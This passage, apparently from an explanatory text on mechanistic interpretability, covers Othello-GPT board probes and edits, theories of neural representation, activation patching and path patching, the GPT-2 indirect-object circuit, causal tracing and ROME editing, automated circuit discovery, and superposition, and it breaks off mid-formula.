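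The choice of direction also matters in models that process both text and images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, subtracted the average visual representation from the average textual one to get a direction, then removed that direction while the models solved text-only problems. Chameleon-7B became 27.6 points less accurate at following navigation instructions but 5.6 points more accurate at evaluating logical expressions. Removing the same direction from a matching text-only model lowered its navigation accuracy by only 2.0 points.

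Two other models in the study, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them. Zhang and colleagues found a single direction in the generation pathway whose removal specifically hurt spatial reasoning. They found no such direction or larger subspace in the understanding pathway, although probes could decode spatial information from it. This is good evidence that the pathways differ, but it doesn't show that the spatial information in the understanding pathway is unused. In the larger Chameleon-30B, the standard direction also failed at first, but the researchers again got a difference of 33.2 points when they computed the direction from complete input sequences.

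A successful edit is much better evidence that a network uses some information than a failed edit is that it doesn't. An edit may fail only because the researcher does not yet know how the network encodes that information.

### A network that plays Othello

The best-known case in which researchers first misidentified the encoding and later corrected the mistake involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

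Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no board or rules. The trained network, Othello-GPT, ranked an illegal move first in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. They then trained another copy without the games that begin with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes this as strong evidence that the network is not a look-up table, because many of the sequences it continued correctly were not in its training data.

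To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reached 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

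Next they edited the board. They picked a square, say a white disc to be turned black, and used gradient descent to change the activation x until the probe reported the new board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α is the size of each step. The update resembles a training step, except that it changes the activation and keeps the probe fixed. They repeated the edit in one layer after another because later layers would otherwise recover the old board from unedited activations. Editing a single layer still had some effect, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains by supposing that several layers build and use the board at the same time.

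If a position has N legal moves, one can take the network's N most probable moves and count the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) did this for 1,000 altered boards in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Measured against the altered board, the predictions had an average of 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' edit. The predictions still fitted altered boards that cannot occur in any legal game.

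Nanda and colleagues also found that the model represents the board linearly. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white. Adding one fixed vector per layer to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation, and left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc in the same way left an average of 0.02.

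The earlier linear probes failed because the "mine" direction means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. A linear probe for "black" needs a direction that means the same thing on every turn, and over many turns the two cases cancel out. A non-linear probe can combine "mine" with whose turn it is to work out the colour. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a linear probe for black and white reached 74.5% accuracy in the paper's own test, but attributes this only to detecting which squares had discs, not their colours.

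Even here, the network does not always derive its moves from the board that can be read from its activations. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. A board completed only in layer 6 cannot explain moves that the network had already worked out in layer 5. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses several methods of finding legal moves in parallel.

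### Black, or mine?

Li and colleagues described their edits as changing black discs to white, and each edit on its own is consistent with that description. On black's turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours", so both descriptions imply the same legal moves. They imply different legal moves only when the same vector is added on different turns. Nanda and colleagues' vector makes the disc belong to whoever is about to move, whereas a vector for "black" would do so only on black's turns. A pattern's causal role can therefore rule out a candidate for what it represents, provided the experiment includes inputs on which the rival candidates would have different effects.

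Some rival interpretations of an activation pattern are true in exactly the same cases. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so "the disc on E6 is mine" is true exactly when the list of moves has a certain complicated property. The network may represent a board, or it may represent many properties of lists. The results with impossible boards slightly favour the board interpretation, because no legal list of moves leads to those boards. But a network that tracked a separate property of the list for each square might handle them just as well. The pattern read as "mine" might also represent "can close a trap for the player about to move", since a player's own discs affect the legality of a move only in that way.

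Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. They have disagreed over whether place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, represent where the animal is or where it intends to go, and over whether a brain area that responds to faces represents faces or some broader category (Richmond, *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*).

It can be unclear which activation pattern carries a representation, as well as what the pattern represents. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers trained on more than one variant of Othello. Directions that a probe found for the classic game could be used to edit the network's board state in another variant nearly as well as directions found for that variant, even though the two sets were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction overlaps with whatever the network uses, but not that the two are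 identical.

### Role, history and function

On functional-role accounts, a state's content depends on what causes it and what it causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a version of this idea in which the causal role belongs to an algorithm that the network carries out. The functional-role approach suits interventions well because experimenters can measure both a state's causes and its effects. Its weakness is that it can't distinguish contents that have the same role. A defender could accept this and say that there is no further fact about whether Othello-GPT represents boards or properties of lists. Harding also allows that it may be indeterminate which of two properties a network represents if nobody can change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

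Some functional-role theorists extend a state's role beyond the system to include the things in the world that the state responds to. This might help with a language model that people use to book flights. It helps less with Othello-GPT, because a computer program generated its training games without using a physical board.

Other accounts appeal to a state's function. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, which Harding uses as an example, a state represents what it correlates with if the correlation helps explain how the system performs a function that selection or learning has stabilised. Training rewarded Othello-GPT for predicting legal moves, and information about whose disc is where helps explain its success. The theory can exclude correlations that contribute nothing to that success. But it cannot easily distinguish between two contents that went together in every training game,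 because training rewarded both equally.

The two kinds of account can differ on whether networks with the same weights but different origins represent the same things. Suppose somebody used ordinary training to obtain exactly the same weights as the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote by hand. Every intervention would have the same result in both networks, since the result depends only on the weights, the input and the edit. The two networks represent the same things if content is a matter of causal role inside the network, but they may not if it depends on a history of learning. No experiment on the finished networks could reveal that difference, so one would have to look at how each was produced. This history is complicated for large language models, which go through several kinds of training with different objectives and then learn new tasks from a prompt. Harding finds it unclear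 whether learning from a prompt should count.

Harding ties content to a particular task, which Yetman thinks is a mistake. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just how she makes one trip. Yetman therefore asks whether a state enables robust behaviour related to what it represents across a range of tasks, and whether it plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. This standard is harder for experiments to meet. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes which moves it predicts, but predicting moves is its only task. The transfer between types of relative clause in BERT is a small step towards the generality Yetman has in mind.

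Richmond prefers not to look for a property that makes something a representation. On this view, scientists who say that a state represents a disc are using the structure of the game as a model of what goes on inside the network. The label "mine" is better than "black" because it leads to a simpler model and to edits that work, and whether the network *really* represents discs makes no difference to the science. This fits what interpretability researchers do, but it helps only if they already have a suitable model. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could then find a state that tracks such a distinction, switch it on and off, and predict the effects without being able to say what it represents.

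### Does a forced error count?

The misrepresentation criterion is meant to exclude states that merely vary with their causes, since a state that could never be wrong would hardly be a representation. The criterion also limits what "information" can mean. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing were simply carrying information in this sense, there would be no false representations. Harding's measure avoids this problem because it is an average over many inputs, and a state can be informative on average while being wrong about some of them.

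When researchers change a disc in Othello-GPT's internal state from "mine" to "yours", the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. This forced error is evidence that the network uses the edited state, but it adds little to the case for misrepresentation. The state is false only if it means "yours", which is what the experiment was supposed to establish. Similarly, if somebody pushes the needle of a fuel gauge to "full" and the driver goes past a petrol station, this shows that the driver relies on the needle. But the needle is wrong only because it already had the function of showing how much fuel there is. Some function-based theories might not call the forced error an error of the network at all, since the earlier layers worked properly and the experimenter overwrote the result.

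Errors that the network makes on its own are more informative. Ravfogel and colleagues separately examined sentences where BERT had originally given the wrong verb the higher probability. Pushing the vector towards "outside the clause", the correct position, lowered the probability of error by up to 16 percentage points. This is close to the test Harding proposes, but it would be more convincing with evidence that BERT had originally encoded these verbs as inside the clause. The edit enlarges the components even when they already have the right sign, so it could also have outweighed an error with another cause.

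Othello-GPT would allow a cleaner test. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games ranked an illegal move first 5.17% of the time. If the probes decoded an incorrect board in those positions, and correcting only the wrong squares made the predicted moves legal, it would be hard to deny that the network had misrepresented the board. Copying in an activation from another game would be a weaker test because, as Harding notes, such swaps assume that the network represented the other input correctly.

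Yetman would drop the criterion because a representation's accuracy does not determine whether using it succeeds. Somebody who always holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways is good enough for a driver who never leaves them. Either map could still be wrong about something, so these cases do not refute the requirement that representations be capable of error. They are a problem for the test, though, because if later layers use a state badly, correcting it may leave the output unchanged or make it worse. The state could therefore have been a misrepresentation even if correcting it does not fix the output.

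## How does activation patching work, and what does a result show?

In activation patching, a researcher copies a value that the network computed on one input into its computation on another. The researcher doesn't have to choose a direction or how far to push along it, unlike in the experiments that edited BERT and Othello-GPT along a probe's direction. Most claims about circuits, the subgraphs of a network's computation said to produce a given behaviour, are based on such patching experiments.

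### Three runs

The method needs two similar prompts with different answers. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is" will do, since both have five tokens and differ in only one of them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the *clean run*, the network processes the prompt about France, and the researcher saves its activations.
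2. In the *corrupted run*, it processes the prompt about Germany, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the *patched run*, it processes the prompt about Germany again, but the code overwrites one activation, such as one head's output at "is", with the value from the clean run. The network computes everything after that point as usual.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation carried something that distinguishes France from Germany, and later layers used it. The usual measure is the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Berlin"), rescaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean result:

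effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. If a head copies the country's name and a later MLP layer turns the name into a capital, patching either one could give an effect of 0.75, because they are two stages of the same route. The effect therefore can't be read as a component's share of the computation.

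Researchers normally repeat the third run for every component. GPT-2 small's 144 heads produce 720 outputs over five positions. Only the 288 outputs at the country and "is" can matter, because "The capital of" comes before the country and tokens receive no information from later ones. Patching the whole residual stream is a common first step. At the country's position before the first layer, the patch turns one prompt into the other, so the effect is 1. At "is" after the last layer, the effect is also 1, since the network computes its answer from that vector. Researchers look for the layers where the effect moves from the country's position to "is". If heads in layers 9 and 10 carry the country's name to "is", as Lv and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, the effect should move around those layers.

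Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The network must also represent that the question is about a capital, but whatever represents this has the same value in both runs, so patching it does nothing. To find it, one could use two prompts that name the same country, one asking for its capital and the other for its currency. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends trying several pairs of prompts and keeping track of what differs between the prompts in each pair.

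### What to put in a component's place

A researcher can also start from the clean run and remove a component's contribution, which is called ablation. Something has to take the place of the old value. Suppose a head writes 11 along some direction when the country is France and 9 when it is Germany:

- *Zero ablation* writes 0. Later layers may depend on a value of about 10, so this can break things that have nothing to do with the country.
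- *Mean ablation* writes the average over some set of prompts, here 10. It removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they share, so the result depends on which prompts the researcher averages over.
- *Resampling ablation* writes the value from another prompt, here 9.

Resampling, unlike averaging, always inserts a value that the network produces on some input. The average of a "France" vector and a "Germany" vector may not represent any country. But a resampled value can still be inconsistent with the rest of the run, for instance if one component now carries "Germany" while the others still carry "France".

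### Restoring and destroying

Activation patching copies a clean value into the corrupted run to restore the model's behavior, which is called denoising. Resampling ablation works in the opposite direction, disrupting the behavior by copying a corrupted value into the clean run (noising). Heimersheim and Nanda use a pair of toy circuits to show that the two methods can give opposite results.

Suppose the right answer depends on two components, A and B, which both work in the clean run and fail in the corrupted run.

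| Experiment | Answer needs A OR B | Answer needs A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A, leave B corrupted | The right answer returns | Nothing changes |
| Destroy A, leave B clean | Nothing changes | The right answer disappears |

In the OR circuit, either component is enough to produce the answer. Destroying A has no effect because B still works, and restoring A alone brings back the whole answer. The AND circuit needs both components, so destroying A loses the answer, and restoring A has no effect while B is still broken.

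A successful restoration shows that the clean activation is *sufficient* for the answer when the other activations start out corrupted, while a successful destruction shows that it is *necessary* when the others start out clean. Neither result implies the other, and a null result in one direction shows little by itself. According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, an unchanged output after a restoration means the relevant information was somewhere else. The AND circuit is a counterexample, because restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged even though A holds half of the information.

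By Woodward's standard, A is a cause in both circuits, since changing it changes the output for at least one setting of B. But each experiment tests only one setting. Twenty other components, each either clean or corrupted, have 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings, and the two standard experiments test two of them.

A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer when it is only part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects the earlier computation. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing. Disrupting either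 one in a clean run removes the answer, but someone who only ran restorations might conclude that the neuron is the whole mechanism.

### Patching a single path

When a researcher patches a head, every later component that reads its output may respond. Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest alone. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, that both add to a running total:

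G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own label makes it possible to change them separately:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Suppose a two-layer network outputs x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)), where f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z². The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The clean output is 1 + 2 + 3² = 12. Ordinary patching replaces f₀'s output with its corrupted value, 0, everywhere it is used, which lowers the network's output by 10, to 2. Patching only the path from f₀ through f₁ lowers the output by 8, and patching only the direct path from f₀ to the output lowers it by 2. So most of the first layer's effect passes through the second. In deeper networks, the effects of separate paths don't always sum to the total effect.

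Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard account of how induction heads continue repeated text. In this account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the token that followed the current one last time. They left the paths in this account unchanged in a small two-layer transformer and fed other text into the remaining paths to the induction heads. The account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the network's prediction error. Adding paths through other first-layer heads at the same positions raised this to 48.6%. The standard account seems to describe a real mechanism, but it leaves out more than half of what the heads contribute in this network.

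### How GPT-2 small finds a name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary". Predicting the recipient's name in such sentences is called indirect object identification, and it has become a standard test case for circuit research. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the network gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. When the right name must have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, not just the higher of the two, accuracy is about 80%, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

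Wang and colleagues started at the output and used path patching to work backwards. In the example sentence, the main steps are as follows:

- Three *name mover heads*, in layers 9 and 10, act at the last position. They give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and copy whichever name they attend to.
- Four *S-inhibition heads*, in layers 7 and 8, steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (hence the "S"). They attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries.
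- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John" and attend to the first, which registers that the name has already occurred. *Induction heads*, working with *previous token heads*, provide the same information by another route.

The S-inhibition heads transmit both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues built sentences that reversed one signal, and found that the position had the larger effect. They also found two types of head they did not expect. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight *backup name mover heads* mostly take over the copying if researchers disable the regular name movers.

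The circuit contains 26 attention heads and uses 1.1% of the network's (head, token position) pairs. But Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running, and the network could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads route the names when the MLP layers are working, but what those layers do remains unexplained.

They tested the circuit in three ways. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference after mean ablation of every head outside the circuit. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average, which they computed over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

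*Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The difference was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the network's performance.

*Completeness* is meant to catch missing halves of OR circuits. If a network has two identical mechanisms and the circuit includes only one, the circuit is perfectly faithful. The omission becomes visible if one removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the network:

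incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If a circuit includes only one of two mechanisms that can each do the task, removing that mechanism stops the circuit from working, while the full network can still use the other. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads gave small scores for the real circuit. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails this test.

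*Minimality* requires every head to matter once some set of other heads has been removed. Each head had such a set, but removing some of the heads changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the full one. Removing random sets of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete.

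Some of the best evidence comes from testing a prediction on new text. If the network finds the recipient by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the network predicted the wrong name over the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result would have been surprising if repetition played no role.

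### Other prompts and other metrics

Zhang and Nanda searched for the same circuit with different versions of activation patching. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, nearly every version of the method detected all three. Using random names changes the names that the name movers copy, while changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps both names and alters which one is repeated.

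The choice of metric also affects which components patching detects. Patching missed one of the negative name movers when the metric was the probability of the right name, but detected it when the metric was logit difference. The probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower the average by more than that, and the head's effect of −0.022 did not stand out.

Probabilities also distort positive effects. Adding 2 to a word's logit multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, but one of 30% to 76%. The same contribution can therefore look negligible or decisive, depending on what the rest of the network contributes. Accuracy is an even cruder measure. In the Paris and Berlin example, a patch that raised the logit difference from −1 to −0.1 would close 22.5% of the gap but leave accuracy at zero.

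Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but it can mislead too. If a patch damages the network so badly that it gives "Paris" and "Berlin" the same logit, the logit difference rises from −1 to 0. The effect is then 0.25, although the patch restored no information about France. It therefore helps to check whether the logit for "Paris" rose or only the logit for "Berlin" fell.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the important tokens, so they don't need a matching second prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise can damage the mechanism being studied. In normal sentences, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After noise was added to the second "John", they split it almost evenly between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only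 about half of it after noise. Swapping a name is better where possible, because the network still processes an ordinary sentence.

### Where does a network keep a fact?

The most influential study based on noise is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It examines where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Its method, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject ("The Space Needle") and then restores clean activations one location at a time.

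Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points in layer 15. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject while processing its last token, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt.

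The size of the peak depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise to the subject made the peak two to five times as high as swapping in another subject. When Meng and colleagues traced MLP layers, they restored several neighbouring layers at once, which typically gives a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects.

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite facts. They treated the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory in which a vector k for the subject retrieves a vector Wk with information about it. Their method, ROME, replaces W with

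W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ,

where they scale u so that uᵀk = 1. It follows that W′k = v, so the subject now retrieves v instead of the old vector. They choose u so that other subjects retrieve nearly the same vectors as before, and they find v by gradient descent, looking for a vector that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. On one set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

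A successful edit at a layer where tracing located a fact is not strong evidence that the fact is stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If editing works because it changes the place where the fact is stored, it should work better at layers where tracing that fact shows a large effect, but it did not. In layer 6, the usual place for edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

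ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested how well edits carried over to paraphrases, tried other editing methods, and tried erasing or strengthening facts. Across these methods and tasks, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the editing task used the same noisy prompts as the tracing.

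These results undermine the argument that a successful edit at a layer proves the fact is stored there. They also show that tracing a fact is a poor way to choose where to edit it. But they do not show that tracing misidentifies the activations that carry the fact when the network answers normally. Tracing copies a vector that the network computed, while ROME searches for a vector that will produce a chosen answer. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, a strong enough vector at one layer can override what other layers contributed. Hase and colleagues take much the same view, that tracing and editing answer different questions.

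Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a more extreme example. Earlier researchers had made a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, selected with probes. The same simple edits hardly worked at random heads, so the selected ones seemed special. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had a high probe accuracy. An edit optimised to produce a behaviour is therefore very weak evidence about where the network normally produces it.

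Localisation can still help with editing if it identifies a step in the mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) compared two ways of choosing which weights to change in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than changing the whole model. Edits to the MLP layers that look up a fact, before other components extract it for the answer, held up better when the researchers asked the question in a multiple-choice format or tried to teach the model the old fact again.

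Average tracing results also seem to be more useful than results for single facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early site in versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In the two fill-in models, edits worked best at the subject's last token, the position tracing had identified, and in layers that partly overlapped the traced range. Results for a single fact can vary with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings was used. Tracing may therefore show where the network handles one prompt rather than where it stores the fact. Developers of editing methods still use it. For instance, *Moir* (2026) uses tracing results to select a block of seven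 layers for each model.

### Circuit discovery in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Newer methods automate the search. One of the first, ACDC, goes through the connections between components and removes those whose corruption has the least effect on the output. Running the network separately for every connection is slow, so many researchers use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient:

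effect on LD ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · (gradient of LD with respect to that activation).

One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation. The gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect is accurate when the output changes roughly in proportion to the change in the activation, and can be inaccurate otherwise.

In an OR circuit, either of two branches is enough to produce the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most automated methods only destroy activations, so they tend to find one branch and discard the other. Gradient estimates may find neither, since slightly weakening one branch has no effect while the other still works. The paper proposes searching both by destroying activations and by restoring them. Connections that matter only when destroyed belong to ANDs, where every branch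 is needed. Connections that matter only when restored belong to ORs, and those that matter both ways make contributions that add up. In the paper's experiments, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function.

Software has made these searches routine. *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers 13 discovery algorithms in one package. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a gradient method to four models with up to about 4 billion weights and keeps the smallest circuit it finds with at least 85% faithfulness. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program by reinforcement learning to remove connections from GPT-2 small. After training on twelve behaviours, the program also found a faithful circuit for one it had not seen. But these searches return a list of connections, so researchers still have to find out what the components do, which took up much of the work on indirect object identification.

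Circuits found automatically can also depend heavily on the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one gradient method selected 5% of GPT-2's connections using indirect-object sentences with two people. The circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit may also look faithful only for the particular values that researchers patched in. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this by using formal verification to prove that a circuit stays within a set error throughout a continuous range of patched values, though only for a chosen set of inputs.

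Researchers have also begun to give the whole task to AI agents, but these agents are hard to test because the early circuits are so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the indirect-object circuit from memory, giving the main types of head and what they do, though it credited the work to the wrong organisation. An agent that reports finding this circuit in GPT-2 small may therefore have remembered it.

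## Which parts of a network should be intervened on?

The circuit for indirect object identification consists of attention heads. The network's designers defined these heads, but training may have divided the work differently. Some heads in the circuit carry both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, so patching one of them changes both. To change only the name, a researcher needs a variable smaller than a head, and the network's code doesn't define one.

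A smaller unit is the neuron, a single number in an activation vector. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so each neuron is at least a distinct step in the computation. The 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream are not distinct steps, because the choice of coordinates there is arbitrary. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would change the numbers but leave the network's outputs the same (ignoring some details of the rescaling).

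Neurons in MLP layers often respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes that this happens because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which the paper calls superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent three features. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, so the network spaces them 120 degrees apart:

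f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is that feature's vector. Later layers read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's vector and replacing negative results with 0. When only feature 1 is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which match the features' actual strengths.

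The trick fails when several features are present together. With features 1 and 2 both at full strength, each reads 0.5. With all three at full strength, the vectors cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as most features for specific topics.

Now set one neuron to zero and read all three features again:

| Feature present | Readings before | Neuron 1 set to 0 | Neuron 2 set to 0 |
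|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Each neuron helps represent more than one feature. Ablating neuron 1 erases feature 1 and weakens features 2 and 3. Ablating neuron 2 leaves feature 1 unchanged but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

Even when the right direction is known, removing it can damage other features. Neuron 1 lies along f₁, so removing the direction f₁ damages features 2 and 3 just as removing neuron 1 does. It would be safer to subtract only feature 1's contribution, which is f₁ when the feature is present and zero when it is absent, but this requires knowing which features are present and how strongly.

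The overlaps are much smaller in a real network. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.04, instead of 0.5. But a network may represent many thousands of features, and edits do have side effects. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions that turn one concept into another in Llama 3.1 8B. Applying the same edits to questions about a third concept made 21% of the previously correct answers wrong.

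### Is every feature a direction?

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes the weak version, that some or many features are directions, from the strong version, that all or nearly all of them are.

Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, including the directions for Othello discs and the Golden Gate Bridge. This evidence also covers features that come in degrees, such as verb bias, the tendency of a verb to occur with one sentence structure rather than another. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) edited a low-dimensional direction for verb bias, and the models' preferences between structures shifted accordingly.

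The weak version is almost impossible to refute because, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a defender can always say that a counterexample was never one of the "some" features. They propose that each claim should name a model, a place in it, a feature and a set of inputs, and should say separately whether a linear probe can read the feature there and whether the model uses it. Otherwise, studies of different things may appear to support each other. For example, one study of "gender" changed "king" to "queen", while another examined assumptions about nurses.

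The clearest counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store what they have read in a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. They looked for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence and tested each subspace by swapping its contents between two sequences. In networks with 1,024 numbers in the state, nearly every swap changed the intended symbols and no others. In networks with 48 or 64 numbers, almost none did, although these networks repeated about 95% and 97% of sequences correctly.

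The small networks had stored the symbols at different scales, much as a decimal number stores its digits. The three digits of 372 all lie on one number line, and only their scale distinguishes hundreds from tens. No direction on the line belongs to the tens digit, but anyone can change the 7 to a 5 by subtracting 20. The researchers' edit was similar. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, they changed the state h to

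h′ = h + sⱼ(e_B − e_A),

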